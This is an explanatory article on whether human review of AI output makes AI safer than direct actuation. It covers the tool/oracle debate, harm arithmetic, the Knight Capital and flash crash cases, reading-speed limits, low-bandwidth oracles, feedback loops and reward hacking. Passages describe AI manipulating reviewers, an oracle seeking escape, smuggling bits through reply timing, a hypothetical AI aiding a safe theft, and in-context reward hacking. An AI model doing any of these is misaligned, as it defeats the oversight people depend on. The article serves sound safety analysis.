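# Safety differences between AI text that people read and AI that acts directly

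## What changes when a person must read an AI's output before anything happens?

An AI's output in a *human-read text channel* affects the world only after a person has read it and chosen to act on it. In *direct actuation*, software or machinery carries out the output with no person in between. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether having a person decide whether to act on an AI's output makes the AI any safer.

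Suppose a company server's disk is nearly full, and an administrator asks an AI for help. The AI writes a command meant to delete a folder of old backups, `/srv/backups/old`, but puts a stray space in the path. The resulting command, `rm -rf /srv/backups /old`, will delete every backup on the machine. If the AI can only reply in a chat window, the administrator reads the command and may notice the space, ask what the command does, or simply paste it into the terminal and run it. If the AI has access to the terminal, the same command starts deleting the backups a fraction of a second after the model writes it.

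### The argument that writing is acting

The case for treating AI text that people read and AI that acts directly alike starts from the fact that writing is an action with consequences. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, says that a machine that only answers questions is still not causally isolated from the world, because its answers reach people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) extended the argument to physical side effects in *Dreams of Friendliness*. A computer that thinks moves electrons and spins a hard drive, which shifts objects outside the room by tiny distances, and these disturbances can grow. One of his commenters gave a more everyday example, writing that a question-answering AI has "rather obvious actuators: it produces advice."

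The argument is that an AI that only writes is no safer than an AI that acts, because every output has effects, a capable AI can choose its outputs for their effects, and a reader is one more step between an output and its effects.

The *conceding reply* is that every output is an action, but outputs that people read differ from outputs that machines execute in ways that matter for safety. To conclude that there is no such difference, one must also assume that a person passes on harm as often, as quickly and as completely as a program would. That assumption looks false for the administrator. She takes time, she can inspect the line and refuse to run it, she can stop before the deletion, and the chat leaves a record of what the AI told her. How much these differences help is an empirical question that the reply does not settle. The reply also covers only harm that comes through the output.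 If an AI does damage while working out its answer, or escapes through a flaw in the computer that runs it, the reader has no chance to intervene.

### Where the dispute comes from

The best-known version of the disagreement began in May 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned Jaan Tallinn by telephone. Tallinn was a donor to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They continued by email into June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky imagined something like Google Maps with far wider knowledge, and he sketched it in a few lines of pseudocode. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action and scores each outcome against what the user wants. Its last line, `report($leading_action)`, reports the action with the best score.

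Tallinn worried that anyone could easily attach a small "master" program to that design, which would take the answers and act on them. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the system for which data packets to send to the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, and he thought doing so was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He said such a loop would "probably though not definitely" be trivial to add.

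Tallinn objected that people would be tempted to let an AI act without a person checking its output first, and events have supported him. In *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a computer scientist's account of his own habits, Rashid (2026) describes giving the coding agent Claude Code almost full access to a virtual machine and later letting another agent change system settings, because it was convenient. But Tallinn's objection is about how long people will keep checking, and it doesn't show that the arrangement is less safe while they do.

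A year after the emails, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) gave the distinction its standard form. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a body of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can replace the "execution" instruction with a "communication" instruction wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution.

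He also wrote that a tool has no wants, so nobody has reason to expect deception from it. This claim is easily confused with the first, but it concerns the AI's internals and is much more contestable. Having a person read an AI's output does not require assuming that the AI has no wants. The AI may be honest, mistaken or hostile, and we can ask what the reader adds in each case.

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky the same year. He complained that an instruction to only make suggestions is an English phrase, far from a design. A program that explains plans must choose among explanations, which requires a model of the reader. If it picks explanations by what they cause the reader to do, the reporting step looks harmless but contains most of the original danger. Some answers would also be too complex for any reader to check. He admitted, too, that he had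 tried to work out exactly what one gains when a human approves a machine's suggestion, and had not got far. Anyone making the conceding reply has to explain what that gain is.

*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a plan that consists of killing one named person after another. An agent could start at once and finish. People following the same plan would grow suspicious after a death or two, however well the wording disguised it, and would stop. But Armstrong adds that a plan people abandon halfway does not reach its goal, so an AI that ranks plans by success will rank highest the plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He judged a tool slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". A commenter noted that ranking plans by success could also improve them, since an AI that expects people to reject a monstrous proposal gains nothing by making it.

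Armstrong's second step depends entirely on an AI that selects its text for the reader's reaction and predicts that reaction well. The stray space in the backup command is an accident, not something selected to get past the administrator, and a careful reader has a fair chance of seeing it. People who disagree about human-read text often do so because some have the first case in mind and others the second.

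Besides tools, researchers also wrote about *oracles*, a name that LessWrong credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even with an AI restricted in this way. They considered physical confinement, ways to check the answers, and psychological weaknesses that a clever AI might exploit in the people questioning it, and concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs free to act. Some oracle designs also limit how much the AI may write.

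Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, made a policy argument against the claim, familiar from Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that economic pressure will favour agents anyway. Byrnes replied that society will have to forbid some kinds of AI at some point, and that a prohibition works best when the line is simple. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), he proposed the rule "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." An outside auditor has at least a chance of verifying that, whereas a rule permitting agents with low enough impact would leave auditors arguing over how low is enough. He added that a rogue employee could probably remove an agent's requirement to ask permission with a small code change, while turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though he was unsure how much.

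Byrnes acknowledged that the rule would not be easy to enforce, would not remove every catastrophic risk, and presupposed that someone had already built oracles that answer honestly and without manipulation. In 2022 he added a note that the post contains errors and does not reflect his current thinking. One commenter objected that an AI which changes pixels also changes the synapses of whoever looks at them, which repeats the argument that writing is a form of acting. A more practical problem is that the rule, as worded, restricts the AI's output to a screen but does not require that a person read it. A camera and a program that reads the screen would comply with the rule and let the AI control actuators again.

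In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a version of this idea called "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would explain the world from observations instead of taking actions in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions from those theories, with explicit uncertainty attached to both the theories and the answers. Like Karnofsky's tool, the design combines a restriction on the system's outputs with the hope that the system would have no goals of its own.

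### From output to effect in five stages

The path from a line of text to a deleted backup has five stages.

| Stage | Human-read text channel | Direct actuation |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The AI puts text in front of a person. | The AI emits a command in a format that a program accepts. |
| Read | The person reads all of it, some of it or none. | The program parses it. |
| Decided | The person accepts the advice, questions it or drops it. | The program goes ahead unless a preset rule blocks the command. |
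| Carried out | The person, or a colleague, takes the step. | The program runs the command at once. |
| Reported back | The AI learns the result if somebody tells it. | The program returns the result, and the AI chooses its next step. |

The *reader* is the person who receives the AI's text and decides what to do with it. The *executor* is the person who carries out the step, who may be someone else. For example, the administrator might approve the command and pass it to a colleague who holds the password for the backup server. Organisations sometimes create such a split on purpose. A *two-person rule* requires two people to consent before anyone takes a step. *Separation of duties* divides a task so that no one can complete it alone.

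Waiting for a person to read an output also increases *latency*, the time between the output and its effect, which may run to minutes or days. It reduces *bandwidth*, the amount of information that can pass through a channel in a given time, because people read far more slowly than programs do.

A workflow may have a *refusal point* where a decision is made, meaning that the next step cannot proceed without a named person's consent. In the chat version of the story, the Enter key is a refusal point. Refusal points matter most before an *irreversible step*, one whose effects nobody can undo in the time available with a reasonable amount of money and effort. Whether a step is reversible therefore depends on circumstances. If last night's backup exists, deleting a working file is a nuisance. Deleting the backups may do no visible harm for months, until a routine disk failure causes the company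 to lose its data.

The difference in the last row of the table is easy to overlook. An AI with terminal access can list the directory after its command, see that the folder is gone, and try something else. It works in a *closed loop*, meaning that it sees the result of each step and uses it to choose the next. The AI in the chat window learns only what the administrator types or pastes back.

### Text that no person reads

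An agent's commands to programs are usually text, and often readable, so people overestimate how much of this text humans read. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a predictive core outputs strings of symbols, including plans and requests to use tools, and a separate runtime acts on those strings by executing the tools and enforcing permissions. The core's text can start having direct effects without any change to the core. The same model can run behind a chat window or a terminal, so "human-read" and "direct" describe the arrangement around a model rather than the model itself.

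*Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), an individual's draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website and not an adopted standard, compares what an attacker gets by tricking a chat model with what they get by tricking an agent. A tricked chat model produces text, but when an agent is tricked, the model's "next token is then an action", such as a tool call that may send mail or move money.

A doubtful case can be classified by asking whether the effect would still happen if no person were there. If an engineer watches an agent's commands but they run whether she looks or not, this is direct actuation. If the agent waits for her to approve each command, the commands pass through a human-read channel, at least in form. A script that someone read once, but that runs every night with fresh AI-written input that nobody reads, is direct actuation from the second night on. A message from one AI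 to another that acts on it is also direct actuation. A question-answering system may fall into both categories, because a model that searches the web partway through its answer sends queries to other people's computers before anyone reads a word. Karnofsky allowed for a small, predetermined set of safe data-gathering actions of this sort, and expected developers to drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended.

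*From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026) draws the boundary elsewhere, using four criteria for when an output stops being advice and becomes an act: causal efficacy (whether the system can change something outside itself), autonomy (whether it chooses the means), irreversibility, and moral salience. These criteria are a sensible guide to which systems deserve scrutiny, but for measuring what a reader contributes, who carries out the output should be kept separate from how much is at stake. Little is at stake when a program renames a file on an AI's instruction, even though no person reads the output first, while a mistake may kill someone when a surgeon reads and follows an AI's written advice.

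### A formula for the harm that gets through

Some simple accounting keeps the separate protections apart:

H = N × a × x × u × L

- H is the total harm over some period.
- N is the number of harmful outputs that would work if carried out.
- a is the share of them that the reader accepts.
- x is the share of accepted outputs that the executor then carries out.
- u is the share of the damage that nobody undoes in time.
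- L is the damage one such output does if nobody undoes any of it.

When an AI acts directly, no reader can reject its output and no executor can hesitate to carry it out, so a and x both equal 1 and the formula reduces to N × u × L. (An automatic filter that blocks some commands lowers N.) A careful reader lowers a, and reluctant or obstructive executors lower x. Latency, good records and a second copy of the data lower u. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It raises a, as does *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when people face many requests for approval, nearly all of them harmless.

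In this example with invented numbers, an AI produces 20 harmful commands a year, each of which would cost a company £10,000 if nobody undid any of the damage. If the AI runs the commands directly, staff notice late and 80% of the damage remains, so the yearly harm is 20 × 0.8 × £10,000 = £160,000. If an administrator must read and run the commands instead, she accepts 30% of the harmful ones and runs 90% of those. Only half the damage remains, because she is present when each command runs. The harm is then 20 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £27,000, or about 17% of the harm when the AI acts directly. If her attention slips and she accepts 90% of the harmful commands, the harm triples to £81,000 and she saves the company about 40% less than before, even though she still runs each command herself.

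The comparison holds N and L fixed, but in practice both may change. An AI without a closed loop may produce fewer harmful outputs that work, and an organisation that trusts its reviewers may give the AI more dangerous jobs. The value of a also depends on the kind of output. An acceptance rate measured on accidental errors is a poor guide to how often reviewers will accept text that an AI has selected to win their acceptance, as in Armstrong's objection.

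Multiplying average rates is valid only if the stages fail independently, and often they do not. Suppose half the harmful commands reach the administrator in the morning, when she accepts 10% of them and repairs most of the resulting damage, so that u is 0.2. The other half reach her at the end of a night shift, when she accepts 90% and u is 0.8. Assume every accepted command runs, so that x is 1. Both rates average 0.5, and their product suggests that 25% of the potential damage gets through. The true figure is 2% in the morning and 72% at night, or 37% overall. Tiredness weakens both her checking and her repairs, which makes this a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason. Multiplication gives the correct figure if u is calculated only from the commands she accepted, most of which came at night. That u is 0.74, and 0.5 × 0.74 is 0.37. Calculating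 it requires following the same commands through every stage, rather than combining an acceptance rate from one experiment with a repair rate from another.

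## How much do reading time and reading speed slow harm down?

The administrator who reads the backup command before running it delays it by perhaps half a minute. If nothing happens in that time, she still deletes the backups and the company loses the same data. Delay reduces harm only when someone or something uses the time to prevent it. She may reread the command, an alarm may go off, or a colleague may mention that last night's copy failed and the old backups are now the only ones. Reading also reduces bandwidth, by an amount that can be estimated from measured reading speeds.

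### What a delay is worth

Suppose an AI writes a new pricing rule for an online shop, and a mistake in the rule makes the shop sell goods below cost, losing £1,000 a minute. Each minute there is the same small chance that someone finds the mistake and stops it, which takes 30 minutes on average. If the rule takes effect at once, the expected loss is 30 × £1,000 = £30,000.

Now suppose the rule must first wait *d* minutes in a manager's inbox and, to isolate the effect of waiting, that she does not spot the mistake herself. If other staff are as likely to discover the mistake during the wait as afterwards, the chance that nobody has found it when the rule goes live is e^(−d/30), and the expected loss falls to £30,000 × e^(−d/30). If nobody can discover it until customers start buying, the expected loss stays at £30,000 however long the rule waits. If discovery is possible during the wait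 but only a tenth as likely per minute as afterwards, the expected loss is £30,000 × e^(−0.1d/30).

| Wait before the rule takes effect | Discovery as likely during the wait | Discovery a tenth as likely | Discovery impossible during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| 5 seconds | £29,900 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| 10 minutes | £21,500 | £29,000 | £30,000 |
| 30 minutes | £11,000 | £27,100 | £30,000 |
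| 2 hours | £550 | £20,100 | £30,000 |

The delay reduces harm here only by stopping some mistaken rules from going live. Once a mistaken rule is live, the expected loss is still £30,000, because the wait doesn't speed up discovery afterwards. To benefit from the delay, a company should therefore make mistakes visible before the rule takes effect, for example by running it on last week's orders while it awaits the manager's approval. If she approves the rule two seconds after it arrives, there is almost no time for anyone to find a mistake.

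A person can also slow harm by carrying out the steps more slowly than a program would. If staff had to apply the mistaken price to each sale by hand and could manage only a tenth as many sales, the shop would lose £100 a minute. The expected loss would then be £3,000, even if the mistake took just as long to discover.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. Its orders were sent to the exchanges by a conventional order router that nobody described as AI, but this is a well-documented case of software acting directly and going wrong. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

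In the days before, Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had traded and so kept sending orders after it had filled a customer's request. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

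At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 such emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them. The company had almost an hour and a half between the first email and the start of regular trading, far longer than most people spend on a chatbot's reply, but it did not benefit from the time. The equivalent in the pricing example would be a mistake that is visible throughout the wait when nobody is assigned to check for it.

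Once the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg there too. The "discovery time" in the pricing example must therefore be counted until someone stops the damage, which can be much later than when someone first notices it.

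The mistake was expensive because the router traded so fast, averaging roughly 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss works out at about $10 million for each minute of trading. A person approving one order every five seconds would have approved 540 in the same 45 minutes. On the rough assumption that losses grow in proportion to the number of trades, 540 trades would have cost about $62,000. The SEC said more generally that fast automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

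### The five-second pause of May 2010

Very short delays can also help if someone is ready to use them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. One of the markets involved was the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that traded entirely electronically on an exchange run by CME Group.

CME's executive chairman gave Congress a second-by-second account of the fall in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). Part of the fall came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 points pushed the price down to 1,058.25, which triggered another stop order at 1,059 that pushed it to 1,056. In all, the contract dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 pm in New York, the exchange's software detected the danger of a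 longer cascade and paused trading for five seconds.

During the pause, the exchange matched no trades, but participants could cancel or change their orders and enter most kinds of new ones. Trading resumed at about 1,056.75, and the price rose more than 40 points within three minutes. Shares had no equivalent pause, and some kept falling for minutes.

CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the regulators' accounts agree on the timing. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, Gensler (2010), then head of the US futures regulator, confirmed that the price was higher after the pause. Slides that the SEC (2010) presented that month date the rebound from the pause. The regulators' final report, as summarised in the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew after the pause,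 even though the large automated sale at the centre of the episode continued until 2:51. But Duffy himself testified that buyers returned when the price touched 1,056, just before trading stopped. The pause probably helped, but we can't tell how much from a single afternoon.

An adult can read about 20 words in five seconds, so hardly anyone can have used the pause to reconsider the market from scratch. It helped traders who were already watching and programs already set up to respond. A software timer can create a delay without any reader, which is a reason to treat latency separately from reading. An advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Regulators chose a longer delay for individual shares. Under rules reported in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash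 crash'* (2010), trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

### When waiting causes the harm

Delay makes things worse when it holds up a step that would prevent harm, rather than the harmful step as in the pricing example. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes diagnosing the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and the SEC criticised the company for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

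Suppose a security program detects intruders on a company's servers and proposes disconnecting the affected machine. An intruder does £1,000 of damage a minute. One proposal in twenty is a false alarm, and disconnecting a healthy server costs £50,000. A person who reads every proposal and catches every false alarm saves an average of £2,500 per proposal. But if she takes ten minutes over each one, the intruders in the other nineteen cases have ten more minutes to do damage, which costs an average of £9,500 per proposal. With these invented figures, having her read the proposals first saves money only if she decides within about two and a half minutes.

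Companies can avoid much of this problem by letting software halt something immediately but requiring a person to start it again. Knight's router had no procedure for halting itself when its behaviour became abnormal. An automatic halt can be harmful, as with a machine that keeps a patient breathing, but stopping an order router for ten minutes would have cost much less than letting it run.

A delay can also move activity somewhere less safe. When a share's price moved far enough, the New York Stock Exchange temporarily switched the share from automated trading to a slower manual auction. Duffy told Congress that on 6 May this sent orders to electronic venues with fewer willing buyers, which made some shares fall further. He was arguing for a pause like CME's on every market, so the example suited his case, but it shows that a delay on one route offers little protection while a faster route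 stays open.

### How much can one person read?

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Psychologists had often cited a higher figure, 300, based partly on short, easy test passages. Readers cannot simply speed up, because the eye takes in only a few letters at each stop and needs time to move on. A review that Brysbaert cites concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

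Someone reading 238 words a minute for eight hours without a break would read 238 × 60 × 8 ≈ 114,000 words, roughly the length of a long novel. The usual range of speeds gives 84,000 to 144,000 words. These figures are for reading ordinary prose. Checking whether each statement is true, or what each line of a program does, takes longer, so a careful reviewer's daily total would be well below 114,000.

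Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, by a common rule of thumb. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 91 tokens a second, or about 4,100 words a minute. That is 17 times Brysbaert's figure for average reading speed. One copy of the model running nonstop would write nearly 6 million words a day, enough to occupy about 52 people reading for eight hours each.

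In the same test, the model used about 139,000 tokens and took 28.5 minutes per task. A person would need more than seven hours to read that many tokens of prose. But this comparison overstates how much a reviewer must read, because much of a model's output is working that leads to a shorter final answer, such as a two-page memo.

Totals for whole companies need even more caution. According to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), customers directly used its models to process more than 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion in the previous quarter. If all of that were English prose, about 50 million people would have to read continuously to keep up. But the total can include text that customers send in as well as text that the models write. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* similarly argued that an earlier Google total mostly reflected computing effort.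 Even if only one token in a hundred belonged to text that somebody ought to check, half a million people would still have to read without a break.

If people do read everything, their reading speed protects them by limiting how many outputs can take effect. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful. Someone who reads 300 outputs a day will come across a harmful one about once a month, while a program that carries out 15,000 a day will carry out three harmful ones every two days. The reader's slower pace cuts the number of harmful outputs fifty-fold even if she rejects none, but it also cuts useful work fifty-fold, so reading makes each completed task no safer until she starts catching mistakes. The limit on volume is therefore most valuable where a few uses are enough. An organisation that needs many uses will want to remove that limit first.

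An organisation that keeps the reader but lets the volume grow gets a backlog. If 150,000 words arrive each working day and she reads 114,000, then after 20 working days she has more than six days of reading left to do. She can let the delay grow, read less carefully or approve things unread. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the last two become the norm, making review nominal, when the volume persistently exceeds capacity. The argument assumes that capacity grows slowly, that outsiders can easily submit more, and that the reviewers or the organisations deploying the AI are accountable for errors. The paper infers this result rather than measuring it, but the backlog arithmetic supports it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

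Some of the proposed remedies require even more reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's final output misses too many errors, so people need to assess its actions while it works. But a person reading at normal speed could read only about 6% of Claude Fable 5's output as it is produced. Close supervision is therefore possible only if the agent stops and waits for her, or if something selects which 6% she reads.

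### Choosing from a fixed list

Designers can restrict what the AI is able to write instead of relying on the reader's speed to limit the flow of text. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which answers a question only by choosing from a fixed list. They assumed a worst case in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and could write at least one message that would lead people to release it. Their safeguard is to leave every such message off the list. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

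Information theory measures the size of such a channel in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two options, two bits between four, and so on. Choosing one answer from a list of n therefore conveys at most log₂(n) bits per question. It conveys less if the reader could already guess which answer was likely.

Suppose the administrator gives the AI a list of 16 backup folders and asks which one she can most safely delete. Its answer carries at most log₂(16) = 4 bits, as much information as four yes/no answers. The AI cannot slip a stray space into a command, because she types the command herself, and its answer is too short to contain an argument. She can also consider beforehand what would happen if she deleted each folder. If losing folder 7 would ruin the company, she takes it off the list, which leaves 15 possible answers, or about 3.9 bits.

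The arrangement is safe because a person checks every allowed answer in advance, and the number of bits determines how many answers there are to check. At a minute per answer, checking the 16 answers of a 4-bit channel takes about a quarter of an hour. A 20-bit channel allows about a million answers, which would take two years of checking day and night. A free-text reply of only 100 letters and spaces can carry 475 bits, which allows too many possible replies for anyone to check in advance.

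The limit applies to each question, so repeated questions weaken it. Ten questions with 16 possible answers each allow 40 bits in total, or about a trillion different sequences, and answers that are harmless one at a time may be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore required the AI to optimize only its reward for the current answer, so that it gains nothing by using one answer to set up later ones. In their example, designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

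The AI may have ways to send information besides its choice of answer. If it can choose which of the next 60 seconds to reply in, and someone or something responds to the timing, 16 possible answers become 16 × 60 = 960 distinguishable signals, or almost 10 bits. The designers can remove the timing signal by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### What still gets through

Bits measure how many options the AI can choose between, and a choice between two options can still be disastrous. If engineers ask an AI whether a pressure alarm is false and turn the alarm off when it answers "yes", one wrong bit may cause an explosion. At Knight, a single yes/no flag switched on faulty code that was already on the eighth server, with instructions for sending millions of orders. People writing a question for a low-bandwidth oracle therefore have to make sure that they could tolerate the consequences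 of acting on any of the possible answers if it were wrong.

Reading speed also limits only the text that people actually read. A 2,000-word script would take more than eight minutes to read at the speed of ordinary prose, but the administrator can copy it into a terminal in a few seconds. She still decides to run it, so the channel is human-read in form, but most of the script reaches the machine without her reading it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes a remark by the pseudonymous commentator roon that people were still reading the code "even 1-1.5 generations ago". That is one person's impression, and it doesn't show how common unread code has become.

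The same paper calls approval without comprehension "meaningless". That seems right for bandwidth, since the reader no longer limits what gets through, but a little too strong for latency. An administrator who pastes a script without reading it still chooses when to run it, and she may be at the keyboard when the first error message appears.

### A billion slow readers

The limits so far apply to one reader, but a popular chatbot has a great many. Because they read at the same time, their combined bandwidth is enormous, even though each reads as slowly as the administrator. If a billion people each read its answers for ten minutes a day, they would read about 2.4 trillion words daily in total.

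Bad advice can also do a lot of harm at a low acceptance rate if enough people receive it. If one careful person rejects bad advice 99% of the time, a single piece of it will probably do no harm, but if a million equally careful people receive the same bad advice, about 10,000 will follow it. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so people who have never met may make the same error in the same week. The harm from some errors adds up, as when 10,000 administrators each delete their backups. Other errors do more harm in combination. One customer who withdraws her savings does not damage a sound bank, but 10,000 customers who do so together may cause it to fail.

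When enough people follow a prediction, they can also make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this in a small simulation where a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and consumers could see the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company actually made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from cases in which nobody saw its prediction, so its training did not reward it for anticipating this effect. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to predict 10.5 for the same company, because people's response to that prediction would bring the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

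Restricting the AI to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. An oracle that names the most promising of 16 shares conveys only 4 bits, but if enough investors buy that share, its price will rise whether or not the company is any good. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended asking low-bandwidth oracles only questions whose best answer would not change if the answer were published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an AI about future dangers, they want the opposite of a self-fulfilling prediction. They hope for a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

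Having many readers does bring one advantage, which is that any of them may notice a mistake and report it. Because readers act slowly, the provider then has time to correct the advice. Suppose the 10,000 people who will follow the bad advice do so evenly over a week. If the first complaints lead the provider to withdraw it after one day, and those who have not yet acted hear of the correction, only about 1,400 people will have followed it. A million programs that execute the same advice on arrival could all finish before anyone writes the first complaint.

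## What does an AI lose when it cannot see the results of its advice at once?

Complaints help a provider withdraw bad advice, but they can also help an AI improve it. A report like "That didn't work, I got this error" is as useful to an AI searching for a way to do something harmful as it is to an honest assistant. In an *open loop*, the opposite of a closed loop, the AI answers without learning what came of the answer. Most chat conversations fall between the two, because people report some results, late and in their own words.

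### Two hundred tries at a safe

Suppose a thief asks an AI to help her open a safe with 20 dials, each with 10 positions. A dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right position. The thief is a willing accomplice, so she won't refuse or grow suspicious.

Suppose an AI is helping a thief open a safe with 20 dials, each with ten positions, and a dial clicks when it reaches the correct position. The clicks let the AI solve one dial at a time, in at most 200 attempts, instead of searching 10²⁰ combinations. If the AI controls a robot arm with a microphone and each attempt takes two seconds, it opens the safe in under seven minutes. If it can only advise the thief, and she can visit once a day, try one position and report whether she heard a click, the same search takes up to 200 days. The attempts and their order are the same in both cases, but the AI that gives advice waits a day for each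 result instead of two seconds.

That delay protects the owner only if something stops the search before it succeeds. If he changes the combination every 30 days, the AI gets at most 30 results through the thief before it must start again, but it could get almost 1.3 million through the robot arm. Relying on the thief therefore defeats any search that needs more than 30 attempts, but only delays one that needs 30 or fewer. If the owner never changed the factory setting and the AI knows it, the thief opens the safe on her first visit.

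The thief can also learn more from each visit. If she moves all 20 dials every day and notes which ones click, she needs only 10 visits, well within the 30 days. This works because the dials are independent. If each dial stayed locked until the previous one was right, she would again need 200 visits.

| Arrangement | Results per day | Longest time to open the safe |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, two seconds an attempt | 43,200 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
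| Thief tries one position a day | 1 | 200 days |
| Thief tries all 20 dials each day | 20 | 10 days |
| AI already knows the combination | None needed | One visit |

### Do language models use the results they get?

The AI in this example makes full use of every click. Researchers have disagreed about whether language models do anything similar. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) describes a test in which models designed a series of biology experiments. In one version, the researchers randomly shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the experiments. The models were insensitive to the change. If AI in general made no use of results, withholding them would provide little protection.

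Later work suggests that language models do use feedback on their earlier choices. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models chose which genes to test over several rounds, and every model did worse when the researchers didn't tell it which earlier choices had succeeded. In *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), Chan and Mora Jimenez had a language model choose the settings for retraining neural networks that solve physics equations. Its first choice, made before it had seen any scores, ranked near the top of a pool of random choices. But when Chan and Mora Jimenez reassigned the scores among the settings it had tried, its next proposal changed in every case they tested.

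These results suggest that better models will weaken the protection. They start from a better guess, so they need fewer attempts, and they learn more from each result.

Withholding results also makes it harder for an honest AI to correct its mistakes. *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment where a language model repeatedly revised a program for controlling a simulated system. When the model received an analysis of how each version had performed, the program's score stayed above 839 through four revisions. Without any results, performance fell sharply. Similarly, an AI with access to the administrator's terminal might notice that far too many backups were missing and stop before its next command. An open loop makes harmful outputs that require a long search less likely, but it may make simple mistakes more common, so N in the earlier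 formula could rise or fall.

### Feedback that makes the output worse

An AI in a closed loop improves whatever its feedback measures, which may differ from what people want. Suppose an AI answers emails for a helpdesk and counts a case as solved if the customer doesn't write back. If customers write back less often after discouraging replies than after helpful ones, the AI may begin to write more discouraging replies.

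In 2024, Pan and co-authors showed that feedback loops of this kind can lead language models to cause harmful side effects. They called the pattern *in-context reward hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose, and "in-context" means that this happens during use, without further training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that a model whose parameters stay fixed can still adapt its outputs to the feedback that accumulates in a conversation. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, describes a version in which the same model writes, grades and revises a text, and the grades rise while the text serves its purpose less well.

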